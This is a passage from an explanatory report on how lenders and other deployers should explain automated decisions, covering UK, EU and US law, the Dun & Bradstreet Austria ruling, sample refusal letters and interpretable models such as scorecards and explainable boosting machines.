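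The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* bases its advice on research that included members of the public. Besides the sector and the impact, it considers the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. A borrower may want reasons she can act on, since she can change her spending, along with an account of the data and its fairness. A patient cannot change her genes, so she may care more about what a diagnosis means and how reliable it is. When a decision is urgent, the ICO puts explanations of impact and safety first. For the refused applicant, these factors suggest starting with the rationale, followed by responsibility, data and fairness, with the other two types of explanation available if she wants them.

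The advice on audience needs more caution. The ICO suggests that people without expertise may sometimes prefer to leave complicated reasoning to a specialist, such as a doctor, who can judge it for them. That works for a patient whose doctor acts in her interest, but the loan applicant has no such specialist, because the people who understand the formula work for the lender.

The guidance from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute dates from May 2020, according to *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI'* (Hackston, 2021). After the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law, the guidance's introductory page, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, described it as under review. The ICO has not yet rewritten it. Its six types of explanation were the same in July 2026, and in October the regulator still listed the guidance among its existing publications, according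 to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

The ICO interprets the new law in a separate draft on solely automated decisions with significant effects. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) requires organisations to give a concise rationale for each such decision, and does not accept a general privacy notice in its place. The ICO's *Technology*, a list of forthcoming guidance, schedules the final version for winter 2026. The draft will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which, Rijo notes, the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

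### When the deployer lacks the evidence

So far the lender has owned its formula and could look up anything it needed. Suppose it rented the formula from a software company instead. The lender would still owe the applicant an explanation, but the company would hold the weights.

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot points out that an AI decision usually passes through several stages, such as data feeds, one or more models, a company's own rules and checks by staff, and that no single organisation may control them all. Companies commonly log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but they often don't log the model version, configuration, thresholds or subsequent processing.

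Suppose the lender refuses the applicant in spring, the software company raises the penalty for a missed payment from 10 points to 15 in summer, and she complains in autumn. The lender's log lists an income of 30, a debt of 12, one missed payment and a score of 46, but the officer gets 41 when rerunning the file. Without a record of the version, the officer cannot tell whether the log is wrong or the formula has changed. The advice to the applicant also changes. A debt of 5 would have brought her score to exactly 60 in spring but would now leave it at 55, so she needs the old weights to contest the refusal and the new ones to plan her next application.

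The AI Act partly addresses the problem. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply clear instructions for use. The German non-profit appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* identifies the parts of those instructions that relate to explanation, including information relevant to explaining the output and measures that support human oversight. Where relevant, the instructions must also describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

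These duties help a deployer understand the system in general, but a manual can't show what the system did with a particular application. Providers must describe explanation features only "where applicable", so they can comply by building few of them. Article 13 has also been postponed to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, while the lender's duty to explain under consumer credit law already applies. Until then, a lender that needs help from its provider has to get it through the contract.

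The lender can keep some of the evidence itself. For each decision, it should record the input values with their sources and dates, the score, the formula version, the threshold, any rule it applied afterwards and any change staff made. For the invented formula, this record fits on one line of a spreadsheet. The ICO's draft similarly recommends using a system that can produce an audit trail of the main decision points, and giving human reviewers access to all the relevant data and original facts.

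The contract has to cover what only the provider can supply. The provider should identify every version, warn the lender before changing anything and keep old versions working for as long as an applicant can complain or sue. It should also answer questions quickly, because a British lender generally has one month to act on a challenge to an automated decision. The provider may be justified in keeping its weights from competitors, but the lender should not accept a secrecy clause that covers the reasons it owes the applicant. The lender also needs permission to show a regulator or court the material it keeps from the public.

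A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large provider. If the provider refuses, the lender should treat that as a reason to choose another product, because a missing record is very hard to recreate after a complaint.

Even a cooperative provider may not hold all the evidence. If a credit bureau supplied the debt figure of 12 and the applicant really owes 5, the software company can truthfully confirm that its formula worked correctly. The lender needs a separate arrangement with the bureau to check and correct the figure.

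### Conflicting needs and layered explanations

Records detailed enough for an auditor would overwhelm most applicants. The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), another part of the draft, advises organisations against overly technical accounts of algorithms or code. But if the lender removes everything difficult, an applicant with an unusual problem may find nothing that helps her.

Young, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *AI Update*, reported that companies also feared detailed explanations would expose trade secrets or let people game the system. The risk of gaming depends on whether someone can change a feature without changing what it is supposed to measure. If the applicant pays off 7,000 euros of debt from her savings, she has improved her finances and the lender should be pleased. If she borrows the 7,000 from her brother and the loan never appears on her file, her score rises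 to 60 while she owes as much as before. The lender can deal with that by asking about private loans, and doesn't need to hide the fact that debt matters, which most borrowers would guess anyway.

The ICO's *Task 6* proposes layered explanations to avoid overloading people. The organisation gives people the most relevant information first and makes the rest available in one or two further layers, for example through links or expanding sections. It should also let them discuss the decision with a competent person. The ICO's draft describes an online retailer that gives customers a short summary of how it decides on credit, links to the details, and adds notices when it uses particular purchases to calculate credit terms.

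For the loan refusal, the opening layer could contain the applicant's three figures, the sum, the threshold and the contact for a review. Behind it, the lender could put the source and date of each figure and how to correct it, followed by how the formula performed in tests and how the lender monitors it. The lender can make much of the material on process available before she applies. Some lenders could also let her try out the calculation in advance, so that she learns about the threshold before any refusal.

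The lender chooses what goes in each layer, so it can hide awkward facts in the later ones. An applicant who doesn't suspect that her recorded debt is wrong has no reason to click through to it. Any fact about her that she could correct therefore belongs in the first layer, even if this makes the letter longer. User testing is needed to find out whether people read and understand the result.

Layering an explanation doesn't keep its details secret, since anyone who can open the last layer can copy it. If some details would help fraudsters or expose another customer's data, the lender has to leave them out of the public layers and reserve them for people with a duty of confidentiality, such as auditors and regulators. The public and confidential versions should come from the same record of the decision. Otherwise the lender may explain a refusal accurately to a regulator but wrongly in its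 letter to the applicant.

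## Deciding what the affected person must be told

A lender with a complete record of its decision must still choose what to put in its letter to the applicant. EU law requires an account of how the decision came about, while US credit law requires a short list of the main reasons. Both require the explanation to be true of the decision the lender made, but neither automatically entitles the applicant to see the whole formula.

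### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading EU case on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

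The scoring company had sent CK a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Going by that information, her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month.

In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled in CK's favour, and the ruling became final. The company gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: the data about her, the formula, the value it assigned to each of her factors, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check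 its account. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a person can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The GDPR lets someone contest a solely automated decision and give her own view of it, and the judges reasoned that she can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Scholars had long disagreed about whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation at all, because only its preamble uses the word. The judges held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation".

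The company had to explain to CK the calculation it had "actually applied", and a clear account of a different one would not be enough. If the real assessment differed from the score she had received, the company had to explain the difference and how it had reached the real result.

### Neither the formula nor every step

The CJEU also held that a company cannot comply by handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the computation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company cannot plead that its model is too complicated to explain, either. At a minimum, the person must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision.

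The invented lender's formula may be too short to count as complex. Even so, the applicant's own sum and the threshold would be more useful to her than the formula alone. If the lender switches to a model with thousands of weights, it will still owe her an equally good explanation, though providing one will be much harder.

The judges suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, the lender could write that she would have got the loan with a debt of 5 instead of 12, which she could understand without doing any mathematics.

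A lender that sent only this sentence would be taking a risk, though. The applicant would learn that debt counted but not that income and missed payments did, and the judges wanted her to know which data the company had used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds that she should understand how the company used them. A safer letter would cover all three features by telling her that a debt of 5 or an income of 44 would have been enough, but a clean payment record would not.

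The judges dealt separately with the accuracy of the data, which people can check through their general right of access under Article 15. The lender would do best to send the data and the explanation together.

Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the CJEU on the case, agreed that people have no right to the algorithm, but wanted them to receive enough information to check that the stated method and criteria led to the result. The court's answer doesn't repeat this test, so the explanation must be true, but it is less clear that the applicant must be able to confirm this herself. She can do so by hand with the invented formula, but with a black-box model she might have to trust the lender or go to an authority.

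### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the interests in access and secrecy must be balanced case by case and a national law cannot fix the result in advance.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must now give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. It can give her less than she asked for, but the GDPR's preamble states that these concerns should not lead to withholding everything.

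A company has an interest in defining its secrets broadly, but EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The hypothetical lender could hardly claim that the applicant's own debt, or the fact that debt counts against her, meets this test, though it would have a better claim for the exact weights.

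Even then, a useful explanation will reveal something. If the lender tells her that 7,000 euros less debt would have had the same effect as 14,000 euros more income, she can work out that a euro of debt counts twice as much as a euro of income. A lender with such a simple formula can't keep it entirely secret and also explain its refusals well. A lender with a complex model would give away less, because a few statements about one applicant reveal little about how the model treats others.

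*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, calls the procedure a first step, since consumers still have no right to obtain the protected information directly. The procedure is also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK won in the federal court, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract, so most will get no explanation beyond the company's letter.

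### Two newer EU texts

As a borrower, the applicant would normally rely on the Consumer Credit Directive rather than Article 86 of the AI Act. The two laws have overlapping but different requirements.

Article 18(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) entitles a consumer to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the creditworthiness assessment, including the "logic and risks" of the automated processing and its "significance and effects on the decision". Article 86 of the AI Act, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, requires a deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken".

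Suppose a loan officer refused an applicant because of her score of 46 and her recent job change. Under Article 86, the lender would have to explain what part the score played and mention the job change. Article 86 doesn't expressly require the lender to explain how the system produced the score, but the directive does, because it specifically mentions the system's logic. A job applicant who can rely only on Article 86 could therefore receive less detail about the model than a borrower.

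Only the directive mentions risks, and Article 18 doesn't define them. A sensible reading would include the risk that the lender's data are wrong or out of date, or that the formula produces the wrong result for someone whose circumstances it doesn't capture. The lender can cover both in a sentence or two.

BEUC argues that the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also govern Article 86. This is persuasive about the purpose of an explanation, since one that gives a person no basis for a challenge is of little use under either law. But BEUC goes too far in treating the wording as the same, because the GDPR entitles people to information about "the logic involved" and Article 86 does not mention logic. BEUC also wants explanations to help people detect breaches of the AI Act, such as missing human oversight, which would require much more information than Article 86 lists. It has asked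 for official guidelines that would settle these points, encourage deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and require a reasoned reply when a deployer believes it owes no explanation.

The directive requires lenders to give consumers some information without being asked. When a lender rejects an application, it must tell the consumer without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her that it did, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. It has to explain the decision only if she asks.

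### The American list of reasons

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's statement of reasons to give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which gives a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt as examples of reasons worth knowing.

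*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, requires that the reasons accurately describe factors the lender actually scored or considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with repayment may puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the bureau considers more than four unlikely to help. If a lender uses a score first and an officer's judgement afterwards, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed.

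The rule does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. If the invented lender were American, it could list only "debt, missed payments, income." The applicant would know which records to check, but not what score she needed or how far she fell short of it.

The bureau had also issued two circulars on how these duties apply to modern scoring systems. The law firm Krieg DeVault notes that Circular 2022-03 covered lenders that use complex algorithms, including artificial intelligence. The circular made clear that a lender may not use such a model if doing so leaves the lender unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against picking the nearest reason from the regulation's sample forms when the real reason was different.

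The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's notice, which says that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its commentary, which the circulars had only interpreted. A lender that uses a neural network must still give the specific, actual reasons for its decision. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But borrowers no longer have a current statement from the regulator that a model's complexity does not excuse the lender. In the EU, a CJEU judgment now establishes the same principle.

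### Compared with whom?

To name the principal reasons, a lender must rank them, and the ranking depends on whom it compares the applicant with. The invented lender could compare her with the average of all its applicants, or with the average of those who scored just above the cut-off of 60. The table shows how many points she lost on each feature relative to each group.

| | The applicant | All applicants | Points lost | Just above the cut-off | Points lost |
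|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 10 | 32 | 2 |
| Debt | 12 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Score | 46 | 69 | 23 | 62 | 16 |

Her main problem is income when she is compared with all applicants, but debt when she is compared with those who only just passed, and income then ranks last. Her application and the formula are the same in both comparisons. Each thousand euros of extra debt lowers her score by two points, so she loses eight points for four thousand euros in one comparison and ten points for five thousand in the other.

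In its commentary, the CFPB accepts both methods of selecting reasons, as well as any other method that produces substantially similar results. An American lender could therefore lawfully give either income or debt as the main reason for the same refusal.

In this example, a lender that lists three or four reasons will mention every feature, and the choice of comparison group will change only their order. With a model that uses a hundred features, that choice could determine which ones appear in the letter. A lender could then run both comparisons and send whichever list sounded better. It can avoid that temptation by choosing the group in advance, using it for everyone and naming it in the letter.

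It is usually better to compare a refused applicant with the people just above the cut-off, who narrowly qualified for the loan, than with all applicants. The average for all applicants includes people with high incomes who would have passed easily. If more of them apply next year, income will look like a bigger problem for her even though the lender treats her the same as before. At a small lender, though, the group just above the cut-off may contain only a few dozen people, so its averages could change a good deal from month to month.

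Neither ranking shows her what change would have been enough to get the loan. She would have scored 56 with either the average income of all applicants (40) or the average debt of those just above the cut-off (7), and the lender would still have refused her. The method suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* avoids this problem because it compares her with the threshold instead of a group. The lender must still decide which changes to mention.

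### Explanation or justification

All these rules are based on the assumption that applicants are better off knowing how the system reached its result. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that this is the wrong standard for consumers. Górski points out that methods for explaining AI grew out of developers' needs, and that banks mostly use them to improve their models. A customer who receives weights or raw attribution scores can't act on them, yet the bank can claim to have complied, a result he calls a "regulatory fiction".

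Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone actually reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the argument that supports it. Like Zerilli and colleagues, Górski compares automated decisions with those of judges. A judge need not describe what went on in her head, but she has to set out the facts, the relevant law and the reasoning that connects them. She also can't just cite an expert witness's view in place of that reasoning, even if she nearly always follows such experts. Górski argues that a bank, similarly, should not be able to answer a customer by pointing to a score. It should give the customer a chain of argument from the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules to the decision.

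He is right about something the lender's sum leaves out. The applicant can check that 50 + 30 − 24 − 10 makes 46, but she can't tell from the sum why a missed payment should lower her score by ten points, or whether the lender may count it at all. Under Article 18 of the directive, lenders must use relevant and accurate information that is necessary and proportionate to the loan, and they may not use social networks as a source. If the missed payment was a phone bill of 15 euros from nine years ago, the applicant's best argument is that it should not have counted, but she won't learn that from the arithmetic alone.

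The main danger is that a justification can be sound without being the reason for the decision. The lender's rules, for example, allowed it to consider the job change, but its formula never used it. In CK's case, the CJEU required an explanation of the principles "actually applied". A good argument for refusing her that was unrelated to the real assessment would have failed that test, just as the "equal weighting" account did.

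The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks. A higher court can overturn a judgment if the judge's written reasons don't support it, and lawyers will hold her to those reasons in later cases. A lender's letter does not bind its formula in this way. Even if an applicant refutes the letter's justification, the formula will score the next person as before unless someone changes it. People also accept a judge's stated reasons partly because nothing better is available, whereas the lender's calculation is available and explains the loan refusal better than the letter does.

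The experiments Górski cites don't justify leaving out numbers altogether. In them, lawyers struggled with passages where software had highlighted the words that most influenced a classification. A short calculation using a person's own income and debt is much more like a household budget and may well be easier to follow.

Górski does not want banks to invent reasons, and he accepts that staff can use technical methods to find out what a model did before they write to the customer. The disagreement is mainly about what she should see. He would let the bank keep the model's inner workings closed if it explains how it used the result, but then she cannot tell whether the argument in the letter describes her case. He also suggests that language models could draft the justifications, and acknowledges that they may state false things convincingly. That risk makes it more important to show her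 the facts and figures behind the decision. The bank should therefore give the real calculation first and then justify the rule behind it.

### Two refusal letters

The invented lender could send the applicant this letter, which resembles many real ones:

> Thank you for your application. We are sorry that we cannot offer you a loan. Our system scores applications on a range of factors, including payment history, and yours did not reach the score we require. Our scoring method is confidential, so we cannot give you further details. You are welcome to apply again in future.

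An adequate letter would be longer:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer program gave it 46 points, and we lend only to people who score 60 or more. No member of staff has assessed your application. Everyone starts with 50 points. The program added 30 points for your income of 30,000 euros, then subtracted 24 for your debts of 12,000 euros and 10 for one missed payment. Please check these figures. If one is wrong, tell us and we will recalculate your score. Compared with people who only just pass, your debts counted most against you. If your debts had been 5,000 euros and nothing else had changed, you would have scored 60 and we would have approved the loan. Without the missed payment you would have scored 56, and we would still have refused it. We use these facts because our past borrowers repaid less often if they had lower incomes, higher debts or missed payments. The score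 can still be wrong about you. For example, it does not take savings into account. You can ask a member of staff to review the score and our decision, and you can tell us anything you would like them to consider. Our review team's number is at the top of this letter. The enclosed sheet lists the source and date of each figure, explains how to contest the decision and gives details of a free debt advice service.

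The poor letter mentions a required score but gives neither that score nor the applicant's. Regulation B specifically rejects this kind of statement, and it does not explain the logic for the purposes of EU law. The adequate letter gives both scores and the steps between them.

The poor letter also misleads her by naming only payment history. The better letter lists everything the program used, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires, and states that the missed payment did not decide the outcome. It also shows the figures on the first page, where she can check them.

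The sentence about people who only just pass names the comparison group, so she can tell what "most" means. The sentence about a debt of 5,000 euros follows the CJEU's hint. It describes only the application she made, because the lender may change its formula before she applies again.

The paragraph about past borrowers supplies the justification that Górski finds missing. The lender may include it only if its records support it, because a made-up reason for using a feature is no better than a made-up reason for the refusal. The remark about savings addresses the "risks" in Article 18(8) and gives her an idea of what to tell the reviewer.

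The details about staff, the review and debt advice come from the directive's rules on refusal notices. EU law would let the lender send those details first and keep the rest until she asked for it, but sending everything at once avoids a second letter. An American lender would have to add the standard notice about credit discrimination, and should list all three reasons, with debt first, then missed payments, then income.

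The adequate letter also leaves out the sentence about confidentiality. If the lender really believed that the weights were a trade secret, it could omit the points and keep the three facts, the outcome, and the changes that would have altered it. If the applicant then asked for the points, the lender would have to submit them to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide whether she could see them.

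## Building explanation into the system from the start

The invented lender could write its adequate letter in minutes because anyone can work its formula by hand. Few real models are that simple, but in several types, the steps that produce the result also explain it.

### Scorecards, rule lists and trees

A point scorecard gives a person a few points for each fact that applies to her and adds them up. People have written scorecards by hand for about a century. Rudin mentions a 1928 model of parole violation that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Today an algorithm can choose the facts and the points from data.

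An algorithm called RiskSLIM produced a five-item scorecard that predicts arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for having two or more prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which the card converts into a risk of 73.1 percent. A score of 1 would mean 50 percent and a score of 3 would mean 88.1. These figures fit a simple formula:

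Risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

Each point therefore multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. His explanation is the card itself, with two lines ticked.

A rule list is an ordered set of conditions, and the first one that fits a person determines the prediction. Rudin gives a list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. To explain a prediction, a court would quote the rule that applied and note that no earlier rule did.

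A decision tree applies a series of tests, and each result determines the next step. Suppose the invented lender first checked whether a person's debt was above 10. It would approve anyone with a debt of 10 or less, and anyone with a higher debt only if their income was 40 or more. The applicant, with a debt of 12 and an income of 30, would fail both tests, and those two facts would be the whole explanation for her rejection. The tree is easy to follow but crude. It treats a debt of 10.1 like a debt of 50, and it ignores missed payments.

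Finding a short model that is also accurate takes a lot of computation. Rudin describes the task as minimising this sum:

Share of training cases the model gets wrong + λ × size of the model

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods added conditions one at a time and might end up with 200 when five would have been enough. The CORELS algorithm, which produced the rule list above, uses mathematical results to rule out huge numbers of lists without checking each one. It found the best list for data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute.

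### Adding up curves

An additive model calculates one contribution from each feature and adds the contributions together. For the loan, its general form is:

Score = constant + f(income) + g(debt) + h(missed payments)

The lender's formula is the simplest case, in which f, g and h are straight lines. The applicant's explanation, 50 + 30 − 24 − 10 = 46, is the calculation the model performed, so no post hoc method has to reconstruct it.

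The lines can also bend. Suppose the lender found in its data that small debts hardly matter, so it ignored the first 4,000 euros and took off three points for each further thousand. The applicant would still lose 24 points for her debt of 12,000 euros and score 46. But she could now reach 60 by reducing her debt to about 7,300 euros, instead of 5,000. Because the same score can call for different advice, a lender that uses curves should show her the debt curve, or at least the point on it that she needs to reach.

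*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model from Microsoft Research that draws such curves automatically. The EBM cycles through the features repeatedly, fitting a very small decision tree to one feature at a time to correct some of the remaining error. It then merges all the trees for each feature into one curve.

An EBM is harder to read than the lender's formula for two reasons. If it predicts a probability, the contributions add up on a logarithmic scale, as they do in the arrest scorecard, so the same contribution can change one person's risk by 23 percentage points and another's by seven. Most EBMs also include some terms that combine two features. If debt counts more against people with low incomes, a term for debt and income can capture that, but nobody can say how much of the term's contribution is due to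 debt alone.

### How an additive model exposed the asthma error

The pneumonia records that made asthma look protective show why these curves are useful. After the original project, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with two-feature terms to those records. It predicted deaths about as well as the black-box models they compared it with, and it gave every feature its own graph. The asthma graph showed a lower risk of death, which a doctor going through the graphs could spot without having suspected asthma beforehand.

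The researchers found a similar pattern for patients with a history of chest pain, who had probably also received faster care. This second finding matters more for the argument because nobody had anticipated it. Once developers knew about the asthma problem, they could have removed asthma from any model, including the original project's neural network, but they were likely to discover unexpected errors only in a model they could inspect.

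An additive model also lets experts correct one curve without retraining the rest. They could set the asthma contribution to zero, but the model would then treat asthma as harmless. A doctor would have to estimate how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatics who stay at home, because hospitals had sent such patients to intensive care and the records therefore lack that information. Other features that often accompany asthma could also contribute to the same error.

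*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such repairs work in an EBM that used data from a US health survey of 442,067 respondents to predict who had had a heart attack. With the same threshold for everyone, the EBM detected 75.4 percent of the women's heart attacks and 89.0 percent of the men's. Over five runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, because other features carried much of the same information. Editing the terms and also giving women and men different starting scores reduced it to 1.0 point.

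Separate thresholds for women and men did almost as well, and they also work with a black box. But with the edited EBM, a reviewer can read exactly what the researchers changed. The edit also widened the gap between women and men in how often the model's flags were correct, from 3.8 to 7.0 points, so someone still had to decide which kind of equality mattered more.

### Rudin's case for readable models

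Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She argues partly that explanations of black boxes are unfaithful, but she also has practical objections that would remain even if the explanations were perfect.

A model with fewer inputs leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and if staff mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake. With three entries per person, 3 percent would. Many of those mistakes won't change the result, but a defendant can check three facts far more easily than 130.

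COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already reflects the crime's seriousness may give it too little weight. If the formula were visible, she could see what was missing and consider it herself.

Rudin's most disputed claim is that readable models need not be less accurate. She relies mainly on the three-rule list, which had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms to COMPAS on the Broward County data. This is strong evidence that courts gained nothing from COMPAS's extra factors and secrecy. It is weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because COMPAS might be a poor one. By Rudin's own account, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. She also cites other studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending no better than readable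 models.

She also draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came when her team could see what a model was doing, notice that the data were wrong and correct them. A benchmark that gives every method the same fixed data cannot measure this benefit.

The rule list also shows that a readable model can be objectionable. It predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record, and some courts would reject a rule based on sex. But a defence lawyer can quickly find that rule and challenge it.

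If readable models are as good as Rudin believes, commercial incentives may help explain why they are rare. She points out that a company can charge for each COMPAS score but could hardly charge for three rules that fit on a card. Good readable models also take time and expertise that many organisations lack. Rudin suggests banning black boxes by law for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. This would be easier to enforce because a regulator wouldn't have to prove that an equally accurate model existed. The lender could also adopt this practice without waiting for a law.

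### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin makes her claim mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of incomes and ages, though she believes developers can make even image models partly readable without losing accuracy. For tables, the strongest competitors are boosted trees and tabular foundation models. Boosted trees add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees that mix several features. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained on many tables, and they can make predictions for a new table after taking in examples from it, without further training.

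*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared such models on 51 carefully chosen datasets. The table below shows some of its results beside those of Bin Tareaf and colleagues. The first four rows give AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last row gives a typical error size, so lower is better.

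| Task | Straight-line model | EBM | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious payment problems (GiveMeSomeCredit) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| German credit data | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| Past heart attack | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |

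On the first credit dataset, the EBM ranks 24 more pairs in every thousand correctly than the straight-line model does, and boosted trees rank about two more than the EBM. A lender with a formula like the invented one might therefore gain most of the available accuracy by replacing its straight lines with curves, and could keep an explanation whose parts add up exactly to the score.

Rudin's claim fails on the wing data. The EBM's error is a third larger than the boosted trees' and 80 percent larger than the foundation model's. Noise probably depends on how several physical quantities combine, which the EBM's one-feature curves and few two-feature terms cannot capture. The gap is smaller for diamond prices, where the typical error is 612 dollars for the EBM and 519 dollars for boosted trees.

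The EBM's results in *TabArena* come from ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. A lender that wanted a single set of curves would have to fit one model and check whether it was less accurate than the ensemble.

Newer foundation models have widened the lead. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the *TabArena* leaderboard from October 2026, which uses chess-style Elo ratings. The best foundation model had 1,957 points, LightGBM 1,411 and the EBM 1,254. Erickson and colleagues calibrate the scale so that a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins in eleven. LightGBM should therefore beat the EBM on about 71 percent of datasets, and the top foundation model should beat it on about 98 percent. On the 13 datasets that involve predicting a quantity, such as a price, the ratings were further apart, at 2,395, 1,515 and 1,150 respectively.

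Elo counts how often a model wins but not by how much, so a lead of 0.002 on credit data counts as much as the far larger lead on wing noise. *TabTune* (2025) estimates that foundation models usually beat boosted trees by two to four percentage points of accuracy. For a lender with 10,000 applications, that could mean 200 to 400 more correct predictions, a worthwhile gain. Nothing in the credit rows above suggests a gain of that size, but a lender would have to test the newest models on its own data.

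Comparisons among readable models are less useful for this question. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but included no black boxes. EBMs ranked first at predicting quantities. They also led slightly for yes-or-no outcomes such as default, but the ranking of the other methods varied, so a provider has to try several. Billa and colleagues report that Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, 2025) found strong evidence against a general trade-off, although that study looked mainly at additive models.

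The two approaches may also merge. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model for a new dataset in a single pass. People can inspect the curves that make the predictions, although the network that produces them is opaque.

The choice of features can matter much more than the choice of model. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two features that tend to follow a heart diagnosis (an earlier diagnosis of angina or heart disease, and a chest scan), every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, roughly 50 times the difference between the EBM and the best model. A screening tool that relied on those features would have looked excellent but mostly identified people whom doctors had already diagnosed.

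*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to an additive one and then to something more complex, and measuring the gain at each step. The invented lender would test its formula, an EBM and boosted trees on the same past borrowers. If the boosted trees did better by only two pairs in a thousand, the lender would struggle to justify making every refusal harder to explain.

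### Named concepts for images

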